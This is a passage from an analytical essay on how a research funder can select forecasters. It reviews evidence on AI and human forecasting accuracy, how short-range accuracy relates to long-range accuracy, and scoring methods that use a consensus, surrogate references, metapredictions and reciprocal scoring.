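Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what this shows. *Not So Fast*, one of its posts, objects that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. Another, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, notes that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems answer newer questions. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many systems also enter every two weeks, so one may eventually come out ahead by chance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also warns that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned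 a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

Good Judgment also suspects that some systems copy market prices, citing the institute's own finding that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that as of August 11, 442 of the 527 entries on ForecastBench had scored worse than the market price they were given. None reliably beat the market price after allowing for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so on this evidence the best humans haven't clearly beaten the market either. Vaticinus Research's *Beyond Brier* (2026) measured how much information forecasts add to a market price and found that AI forecasts added almost none through May 2026. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but only one human round was available.

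Copying market prices can't explain the AI systems' success on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on the institute's preliminary leaderboard in July. Whether the systems rely on copying does matter for research plans, because these rarely have a market price to copy.

Tests on Metaculus give people and bots the same questions at the same time, so the comparison doesn't rely on old human scores. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters scored 1.25 points a question higher than the ten best bots, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

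### Testing people who can use AI

Many ordinary candidates would do better by copying an AI system, and this matters to the funder whether or not AI has matched the very best humans. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd against 1,130 people in Metaculus's open spring tournament, so a candidate who had submitted its forecasts would have finished in the top 3%. Part of the bot's high rank came from answering more questions than most people did. Against the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it again came 33rd.

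An unsupervised tournament may therefore measure which candidates use AI and how good their tools are. The funder can't watch candidates for nine months, but it can hold supervised sessions in which they read printed plans without internet access and give one probability for each plan. At 20 minutes a plan, 25 plans take just over eight hours. The candidates need no supervision after that, while the funder waits for the outcomes.

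If overseers will use AI in the job, the funder may prefer to test the person and the tool together. The funder should give everyone the same tool and record the forecasts the tool makes on its own. Otherwise, people who add nothing to a good tool would look like excellent forecasters.

Subtracting the AI's Brier score from each candidate's doesn't show what a person adds. When everyone answers the same questions, it lowers all the scores by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. A better test is whether averaging the person's forecast with the AI's improves on the AI alone. For each question,

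score of the average = average of the two scores − (person's forecast − AI's forecast)² / 4.

The more the person and the AI disagree, the more the last term improves the combined score. Over many questions, adding the person's forecasts improves on the AI alone if the person's average score is worse than the AI's by less than half the mean squared difference between their forecasts.

| Candidate | Score alone | Mean squared difference from AI | Score when averaged with AI |
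|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.160 | 0.00 | 0.160 |
| Joel | 0.180 | 0.06 | 0.155 |
| Karin | 0.180 | 0.02 | 0.165 |

Ines has the best score, but she may have copied the AI, and her forecasts add nothing to the AI's. Joel is less accurate alone, but he and the AI make different mistakes, so combining their forecasts improves accuracy. Karin has the same score as Joel but disagrees with the AI less often or less strongly, and averaging in her forecasts makes the result worse.

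Gains like Joel's are hard to detect. If luck gives the improvement on each question a standard deviation of about 0.1, the formula used earlier for comparing two candidates requires (1.96 × 0.1 / 0.005)², or about 1,500 questions. The funder will never have that many, so it can't reliably rank individual candidates by what they add. But it can measure how much each candidate's forecasts differ from the AI's without waiting for outcomes. If a candidate's unsupervised forecasts follow the AI's closely but their supervised forecasts don't, the funder should rely on the supervised score.

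## Check whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy

The leaders of a tournament have shown that they can forecast a few months ahead, but the funder needs people who can forecast five years ahead. Any test with early answers can identify these people only if short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock studied 284 experts who forecast political and economic events. Experts who did better on short-term questions also tended to do better on long-term ones, with correlations of 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. Tetlock later told Open Philanthropy that "short-term" meant one or two years and "long-term" usually meant three to five. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due in time for the book, so the correlations cover the funder's five years but hardly anything longer.

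For discrimination, which matters more to the funder, the true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.44. It could be higher because luck affected both sets of scores. If each set had a reliability of 0.6, for example, the correlation between the underlying skills would be 0.44 / 0.6 = 0.73 by the attenuation formula. It could be lower because the experts made their short-term and long-term forecasts about the same countries. One short-term question asked whether the largest party in a legislature would keep its position after the next election, and the long-term version asked about the next two elections. An expert who correctly guessed one landslide could score better on both questions, so some of the correlation may come from shared events.

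The experts' accuracy was only slightly lower for long-term forecasts than for short-term ones. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of the book, their short-term forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes and their long-term forecasts about 13%. Even the short-term figure is low, so accuracy had little room to fall.

The Good Judgment Project's data suggest that choosing the right people matters more at longer ranges. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters picked the more likely side roughly as well as chance, while superforecasters did much better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. But questions that stay open for a year may differ in other ways from those that close sooner. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, which analyses records from public forecasting sites, finds too many such confounders to draw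 a confident conclusion.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked a few people to forecast events 5, 10 and 25 years away. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last ones came due in 2022.

For the nuclear questions, participants forecast whether a country would declare that it had nuclear weapons and confirm this with a test explosion. Thirteen people, including four specialists, answered in 1988, and 34 people, including 11 specialists, answered in 1997. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation, and nine of them specialized in that subject.

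| Topic | Questions | Changes within 25 years | Specialists' Brier score | Generalists' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 42 | 12% | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 40 | 23% | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The scores, which are averages over all three ranges, look excellent partly because the events were rare. Someone who ruled out every new nuclear power would have scored about 0.08. The specialists did much better than that, and nearly all of their advantage over the generalists was in discrimination, where they scored 0.046 to the generalists' 0.023. On borders, the small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Both groups still beat a formula that always predicted the actual frequency of border changes, which nobody could have known in 1997.

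Average error grew by about 0.002 a year on nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year on borders, so accuracy fell faster on borders, where specialists had no advantage. This fits the hope that people who understand a subject well enough to forecast it at short range will keep some of their advantage at long range, but the comparison covers only two topics.

A worse Brier score at longer range also doesn't prove that people have lost skill. Of the 42 nuclear questions, one had the answer "yes" after five years and five did after 25 years. A forecaster who always stated the correct frequency would have scored 0.02 at five years and 0.10 at 25, because the outcomes were more uncertain at 25. The funder should compare candidates with one another at each range instead of comparing a candidate's five-year score with their one-year score.

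Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. It was a side project with few participants and crude measures of expertise. Most people finished the nuclear questions in about an hour, which left them less than a minute for each forecast. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero.

The nuclear result also depends on only India, Pakistan and North Korea. The significance tests treated a country's 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts as separate evidence, although one nuclear explosion could settle all three. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, but disappeared when they assumed there had been a nuclear war, so a single event could change the comparison substantially.

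Long-range forecasts also require a calculation that short-range ones don't. If an event has the same probability f in each period, its probability over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of being abandoned each year. Its chance of being abandoned within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. A candidate who gives 10% for one year and 12% for five may understand the plan well but fail to account for the extra time. The funder can check for this immediately by asking for both probabilities. If the five-year figure looks too low, the funder should ask why, because the candidate may have a good reason to think that nearly all the risk falls in the first year.

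### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A newer study has more participants and better records, but most of its questions don't have answers yet. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

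Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. This resembles the earlier evidence on credentials, in which having a minimum of knowledge or skill mattered more than differences above it.

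Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The funder should therefore score a simple rule alongside its candidates, such as predicting the usual success rate in its field for every plan. If no candidate beats the rule, the test gives the funder little reason to prefer the top-scoring candidates to it.

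The organisers also compared people's short-range accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so more accurate forecasters showed little tendency to give higher or lower estimates than other people. Nobody knows the answers for 2100 yet, so this comparison can't show whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy.

Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 5%. Four people with good short-range records estimate it at 4%, 5%, 5% and 6%, and four with poor records estimate it at 1%, 1%, 9% and 9%. Both groups average 5%, so short-range accuracy doesn't correlate with the size of the estimates, even though the people with good records are much closer to the truth. A strong correlation would not have proved that forecasters with good short-range records were right about 2100 either, because they could all share the same mistake.

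Given this result, the funder can't use short-range records to choose between equally accurate people who disagree about a distant risk. The next group of questions, which resolves in 2030, will properly test whether the people who were most accurate up to 2025 were also most accurate eight years ahead.

### What the AI questions say about the two groups

The results on the tournament's AI questions seem to contradict the tie between superforecasters and experts. Three of the questions were about scores on language-model tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). A fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned in 2022 to what happened.

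| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The experts' probability for an outcome divided by the superforecasters' measures how strongly that outcome favours the experts. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, and if progress had stalled in 2022, the superforecasters would probably have won on every question. Treated as a single event with the average probabilities, the outcomes favour the experts by only 24.6 / 9.7, or about 2.5 to 1. If the outcomes were independent, we could instead multiply the four ratios to get about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

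On the climate questions, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The cancer researchers described earlier were similarly more hopeful about results in their own specialty.

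A handful of questions about one trend therefore can't rank the groups, because the results mainly show who leaned in the direction the trend happened to take. The funder would have the same problem if it tested candidates on 30 plans that all relied on one new laboratory method, since the method's success or failure would decide most of the answers. It should spread its questions over several fields and methods, and include some where optimists would do badly.

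### Forecasts of AI progress since 2025

Forecasters in later surveys erred in both directions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people. Most of them were fairly junior in AI and expected very rapid progress.

| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
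| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted most benchmark scores well but underestimated revenue by almost half, even though the forecast looked only a year ahead. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. Many forecasters said they expected revenue to double or triple. Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from faster growth than they expected. A funder that tested these people only on benchmark scores could have trusted their forecasts of AI's economic effects too much.

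People who expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-range forecasts as those who expected it later. As in the risk tournament, this shows only that short-range accuracy did not favour either long-range view.

Forecasters who expect rapid progress have also overshot. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of that year. The best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the overall pace of progress at about 70% to 90% of what the scenario predicted. The funder therefore can't find good forecasters of AI by choosing whoever expects the fastest progress.

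*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel, LEAP, that could eventually provide better evidence on individuals. Its 339 experts answer monthly surveys, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. For many questions, each person forecasts the same quantity at several dates, such as 2027, 2030 and 2040. Once enough dates have passed, the organisers can check whether the people who were closest on the early dates are also closest on the later ones.

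Its first results cover the panel as a whole. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the post that the set has only 15 problems, so the jump from 14% to 33% would be about three more correct answers, though the panel expected that improvement to take five years.

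In spring 2026, the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey had closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The two groups had made similar forecasts in both cases, so the outcomes give little evidence about which group to trust.

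### A proof that arrived early and a question that is still open

LEAP also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Between August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) shows that experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving a chance of 50% or more and another quarter giving 10% or less.

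Just over a year later, on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. Alpöge had found the proof with the AI model Claude. It is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. In September, OpenAI had already released a solution to another of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations.

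The experts who gave low probabilities seem to have been badly wrong, but LEAP's question has not resolved. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Alpöge released code without a conventional paper, so the two-year wait may not have started. The answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no", even though AI produced the proofs in 2026.

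Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed the waiting period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland gives a 2% chance for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the answer for 2027 is "no", Mayland will have earned a better Brier score than the median expert (0.0004 against 0.01) by reading the rules carefully.

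The ranking in 2030 could depend on how quickly the institute acts rather than on who understood AI better. If it recognises a solution by then, Mayland will score 0.36 and the median expert 0.64, where lower scores are better. If it doesn't, Mayland will score 0.16 and the median expert 0.04. Recognition could easily come too late, because the institute took more than seven years after publication to award the only prize it had given when LEAP asked the question.

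The funder's own question has the same weakness. A team might reproduce a plan's main result in year four but publish it in year six, and the referees would record a failure. For each plan, the funder could ask separately whether a team will reproduce the result and whether the reproduction will be published by the deadline. Comparing the two would show whether a candidate misjudged the science or the speed of publication.

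### How much of a short-range advantage to count on

None of these studies reports a correlation between the accuracy of forecasts a few months ahead and the accuracy of judgements of research plans five years ahead, but the funder can still work out how that correlation would affect the validity of short-range scores. The correlation of 0.40 between seasons of the Good Judgment Project implied that a season's scores correlate at about 0.63 with short-range forecasting skill. If short-range scores are related to long-range skill only through short-range skill, their validity for judging five-year research plans is about 0.63 times the correlation between the two skills.

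| Correlation between short- and long-range skill | Validity of a season's scores | Typical appointee is better than |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.63 | 90% of applicants |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 69% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

Tetlock's data on experts make a correlation of 0.7 between short-range and long-range accuracy plausible for political questions over three to five years. For research plans, 0.4 is a more cautious guess. If the correlation is 0.4, a season of forecasting would be slightly less useful than a one-hour reasoning test with a validity of 0.28, so the funder has good reason to measure the correlation before paying for a long tournament.

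The funder can check this with old plans whose outcomes it already knows. For one set, candidates estimate the chance that each plan met an early milestone, such as recruiting enough participants within a year. For a second set, they estimate the chance that another team reproduced each plan's main result within five years. The funder then calculates the correlation between candidates' scores on the two sets. Using different plans for each set prevents one surprise from affecting both scores.

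With 25 questions in each set, each score has a reliability of about 0.53, based on the earlier estimate. The scores should then correlate at about 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.37 if the two skills correlate at 0.7, and at about 0.16 if the skills correlate at 0.3. With 100 candidates, the margin of error is about ±0.2, so the test could distinguish a strong link from no link but might not distinguish it from a weak one.

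Old plans also make the five-year questions easier than they would have been at the time, because candidates know which methods and theories have since succeeded. The funder can reduce this advantage, but not remove it, by choosing plans from fields where opinion has changed little or by leaving out plans from candidates' own specialties. Where possible, it should give more weight to scores on the old five-year questions than to scores on new questions that resolve in months, because the old questions at least require the judgement that the panel will have to make.

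## Score candidates against the consensus of other judges

The funder won't have answers for five years on the new plans it wants graded. But if 100 candidates each estimate a plan's chance of success, the funder can score them the same day by how close each estimate is to the combined estimate of the others. Atanasov and Himmelstein call such measures intersubjective.

### Proper proxy scoring

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) keeps the Brier score but replaces the outcome with a stand-in, such as the group's combined forecast. If a candidate states q and the others' combined forecast is c, the candidate scores (q − c)². A candidate who gives a plan 60% when the others' combined forecast is 70% scores 0.01.

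This ranks candidates correctly if the consensus is unbiased. Let θ be the plan's true chance of success, meaning the best probability that anyone could give on today's evidence. An unbiased consensus may miss θ on any one plan, but its misses average zero. If they have variance v and are unrelated to the candidate's own errors, the candidate's expected score is

(q − θ)² + v.

If the funder waited for the outcome instead, the formula derived earlier for the Brier score would apply:

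(q − θ)² + θ(1 − θ).

The candidate's forecast affects only the first term, which is the same in both formulas. So the candidate whose forecast is closer to the true chance has the better expected score under both.

The consensus can also involve less luck. Suppose two candidates grade plans that each have a true chance of 70%. One always says 70% and the other always says 50%, so their expected scores differ by 0.2² = 0.04. On a single plan, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

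2 × gap between the forecasts × standard deviation of the reference answer.

An outcome that is 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of 0.46, which gives 2 × 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.18. A consensus that typically misses the true chance by 0.10 gives 2 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04. By the earlier formula for comparing two candidates, the funder would need 81 plans to score them against outcomes, but four to score them against the consensus. An unbiased consensus is never noisier than the outcome, because a quantity that is always 0 or 1 varies at least as much as any other quantity between 0 and 1 with the same average.

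A plain average of forecasts tends to be too cautious, though. Witkowski and colleagues explain this with a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, each with equal probability. Two people toss it once each in private, and both get heads. Each should give the next toss a 68% chance of heads, but someone who knew about both tosses would give it 76%. To adjust for this, they push the average forecast m away from 50%:

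adjusted average = m^α / (m^α + (1 − m)^α).

With α = 2, the value they used, an average of 70% becomes 84%. If everyone has seen the same evidence, the average needs no adjustment.

They tested the method on forecasts that 426 members of the Good Judgment Project made in the first week of 98 questions. For 210 pairs of forecasters, they checked whether the one with the better consensus score on one set of questions also scored better against outcomes on another set of 30. Outcomes are an imperfect guide too, since the forecaster who scored better against outcomes on one set of 30 also did so on another only 71% of the time. After allowing for this, they estimate that consensus scores on 30 questions identify the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for outcomes on 30 questions.

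Scoring candidates against the consensus worked slightly better than scoring them against outcomes when there were four or fewer questions, and worse when there were more. We would expect this if the consensus has little noise but some bias, because adding questions reduces noise but not bias.

### When the consensus is wrong

Suppose a plan's true chance of success is 0.70, but the other candidates have overlooked a strength in its design and their consensus is 0.40.

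| Candidate | Forecast | Score against the consensus | Squared distance from the true chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| Idris | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0 |

Idris is exactly right but gets a score 36 times as bad as Vera's. The consensus score has three parts:

(q − c)² = (q − θ)² + (c − θ)² − 2(q − θ)(c − θ).

The first term is the candidate's own squared error, and the second is the same for every candidate. The third improves the scores of candidates who err in the same direction as the group. For Vera it is 2 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.15, which cancels nearly all of the sum of the other two.

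Over many plans, the third part averages out if candidates' errors are unrelated to the group's, but not if the whole field overrates plans that use a fashionable method. Adding more plans of that kind would only make the funder more confident in the wrong candidate.

The funder can't tell from the forecasts alone whether Vera or Idris is right, but it can use old plans to check whether the group tends to be too optimistic. If the consensus on old plans was 20 points too high on average, the funder can subtract 20 points before scoring the new ones. This corrects a general bias but not a shared mistake about one kind of plan. In the DNA replication example described earlier, all 12 experts accepted the mistaken account, so a thirteenth who caught the error would have had the worst consensus score.

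### Surrogate scoring rules

If the funder knows how often a reference answer is wrong, it can correct the scores for those errors. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a method for yes-or-no answers. Let e₁ be the share of true successes that the reference answer wrongly calls failures, and e₀ the share of true failures that it wrongly calls successes. Let S₁ be the candidate's Brier score if the plan succeeds and S₀ the score if it fails. The corrected score is

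- [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if the reference answer is "success"
- [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) if it is "failure".

Suppose the funder pays for a quick pilot replication of each plan. It knows from past cases that pilots fail for 10% of plans that later succeed and work for 30% of plans that later fail. A candidate gives one plan an 80% chance of succeeding, so S₁ is 0.04 and S₀ is 0.64. If the pilot works, the candidate scores (0.7 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.64) / 0.6 = −0.06. If it fails, the candidate scores (0.9 × 0.64 − 0.3 × 0.04) / 0.6 = 0.94.

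Neither number is a Brier score this forecast could receive, but their expected value equals the correct score in both cases. If the plan would succeed, the pilot works 90% of the time, and the expected score is 0.9 × (−0.06) + 0.1 × 0.94 = 0.04, which is S₁. If the plan would fail, the pilot works 30% of the time, and the expected score is 0.3 × (−0.06) + 0.7 × 0.94 = 0.64, which is S₀.

Without the correction, scoring against the pilots would reward the wrong forecasts. A plan with a 20% chance of success has a 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% chance of a working pilot, so a candidate who said 42% would beat one who correctly said 20%.

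The correction makes scores noisier because it divides by 1 − e₁ − e₀. For plans with an even chance of success, the funder would need 256 pilots instead of 96 real outcomes, or about 2.7 times as many. If the two error rates add up to 1, the reference answer carries no information and the formula divides by zero.

Liu and Chen also show how to use other people's answers as the reference without knowing their error rates. Suppose 40% of plans succeed and reviewers have the same error rates as the pilots, approving 90% of plans that will succeed and 30% of plans that will fail. One reviewer will approve 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54% of plans. Two reviewers will both approve 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.3² = 38%, and three will all approve 0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.3³ = 31%. The funder can observe these three percentages and calculate the error rates from them. It doesn't need to know exactly how many plans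 succeed, only whether more or less than half do.

This works only if the reviewers make their errors independently and each is equally likely to err on every plan. If they share a mistake, they will agree more often, and the funder will misjudge their error rates. If all reviewers give identical answers, the percentages are consistent with a group that never errs. So the method can correct for careless reviewers, but it can't help Idris if the whole field shares one wrong belief.

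Liu and Chen tested this method on seven sets of human judgements, and it ranked people in much the same order as their true scores did. In data from a forecasting competition, its scores were also close to participants' actual average Brier scores.

### How closely consensus scores track accuracy

In most forecasting tournaments, people answer different questions at different times, which makes consensus scores hard to evaluate. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, avoided this by having everyone forecast the same events at the same times. According to the slides for their *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, they recruited 406 online workers for five rounds of questions about economics, politics and COVID-19 around the US election of November 2020. Most of the analysis covers the 175 who took part in every round.

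They scored each person by the Brier score that the crowd would expect that person to get. In their example, a student gives a 15% chance of finishing a dissertation by the end of the year, and a crowd of experts gives 25%. The student's Brier score will be 0.7225 if the dissertation is finished and 0.0225 if it isn't, so the expected score is 0.25 × 0.7225 + 0.75 × 0.0225 = 0.1975. If q is the person's forecast and c is the crowd's, the expected score always equals (q − c)² + c(1 − c). The second term is the same for everyone who answers the question, so the ranking is the same as under proxy scoring.

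For single forecasts, the expected score correlated at 0.56 with the real Brier score. Averaging each person's scores over the whole study raised the correlation to 0.66. But that figure compares the two scores on the same questions, so when the crowd happened to lean the right way on an event, everyone close to the crowd did well on both measures. When the two scores come from different questions, the correlation is about 0.44. Himmelstein and colleagues found that consensus scores on half of the questions predicted accuracy on the other half almost as well as real accuracy on the first half did.

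A validity of 0.44 would make the funder's typical appointee better than about 81% of applicants. The advantage is probably smaller, because the funder's applicants have passed a screening and probably differ less from one another than a group of online workers would. If their consensus scores vary half as much, the range formula lowers 0.44 to 0.24, and the typical appointee is better than about 68% of applicants. The evidence also comes from about a dozen questions, several of which depended on the same election.

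The scores were better at identifying poor forecasters than at telling good ones apart. When Himmelstein and colleagues picked one person at random from the 50 with the best consensus scores, that person was less likely to make large errors than someone picked from the whole group. Selecting people this way didn't make large crowds more accurate, but a single person selected this way did about as well as a much larger random group. The funder could therefore use consensus scores to reject candidates whose judgments are far from everyone else's without a good reason. It should read those candidates' written reasons first, since one of them may be Idris.

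### Metapredictions

Candidates who know that the funder rewards agreement have a reason to hide their disagreements. If Idris thinks a plan has a 70% chance of success but expects the others to say about 40%, he gains by saying 40% too. The funder can avoid this by asking each candidate how likely the plan is to succeed and what the other candidates will say on average. The second answer is a metaprediction. If the funder scores only the metaprediction against the group's average, Idris can state his real forecast without a penalty. If he predicts that the others will average 42% and they average 40%, his metaprediction has a squared error of (0.42 − 0.40)² = 0.0004.

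Himmelstein and colleagues found that metapredictions can serve as a consensus score that gives people no incentive to misreport. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a larger study in which 894 people made both forecasts and metapredictions. Intersubjective scores measured forecasting ability more efficiently than outcome-based scores, which fits the calculation that an outcome can be a noisier reference than a crowd. In the paper's simulations, this advantage held only under certain conditions.

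In *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, Helmer, Zhu and colleagues asked people to make their own forecasts and to predict the answers of an average forecaster and a superforecaster. People who predicted others' answers accurately also tended to make accurate forecasts. Participants then saw all three sets of answers and chose the one they thought was most accurate. Those who correctly chose their own tended to be more accurate forecasters.

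A good metaprediction shows that a candidate knows what the field thinks, which usually requires knowing something about the subject. But a well-connected candidate with no judgement of their own could do just as well as Idris, so the funder can't use metapredictions alone to find people who know more than the field. Comparing metapredictions with the forecasts, as the Bayesian truth serum does, can sometimes reveal an informed minority.

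### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues use metapredictions to get forecasts on questions that may never have an answer. They divide skilled forecasters into separate panels and reward each person for predicting the other panel's median forecast. If the members of each panel expect the other panel to look carefully for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

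They first tested this on ten questions that had answers within weeks, such as the price of oil and the temperature in New York on June 30, 2021. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters. The third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations of the lottery group's errors.

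| Group | People | Median error | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prizes | 423 | −0.53 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | 44 |
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | 37 |
| Superforecasters, with accuracy prizes | 17 | −0.87 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as rewarding accuracy, and both worked better than the lottery. On a second measure, which used participants' full ranges instead of their middle estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better (−0.61 against −0.51). The experiment shows that people try as hard to match a respected panel as to match reality. But the funder needs to know whether the people who matched the panel best were also the most accurate, and the experiment doesn't establish that.

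In the second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 under 13 different policies. The teams worked for two weeks in the summer of 2020 without contact with each other, and ranked the policies by lives saved in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.83). Some of that agreement was easy to reach because two of the policies were each a bundle of three others on the list, and almost anyone would rank a bundle above its parts.

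The forecasters were much less successful at predicting total deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. These errors don't show that their policy ranking was wrong, and some later research supported parts of it. The forecasters put a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom, and a European study also found restrictions on large gatherings among the least effective measures. But they ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

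Two panels can also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all predict the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they settle on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one of them will always do the careful work, only 500 million is stable.

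Rewarding agreement also discourages people from using information that the other panel lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest countering this with large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the other team will miss it only 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5% of the time. But if the fact is specialist knowledge that each person has a 2% chance of finding, the team will miss it 36% of the time. In an anonymous survey after the second study, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, and they estimated the average difference at about 15%.

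The more serious objection for the funder is that honest, hard-working panels can share an error. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, which is enthusiastic about the method overall, points out that forecasters could match a leading study of COVID-19 policies by finding it and repeating its results. Two panels relying on the same paper would agree with each other even if the paper was wrong. The funder can check for this by asking panel members to list their sources. If both panels relied on the same few papers, their agreement adds little to one panel's opinion.

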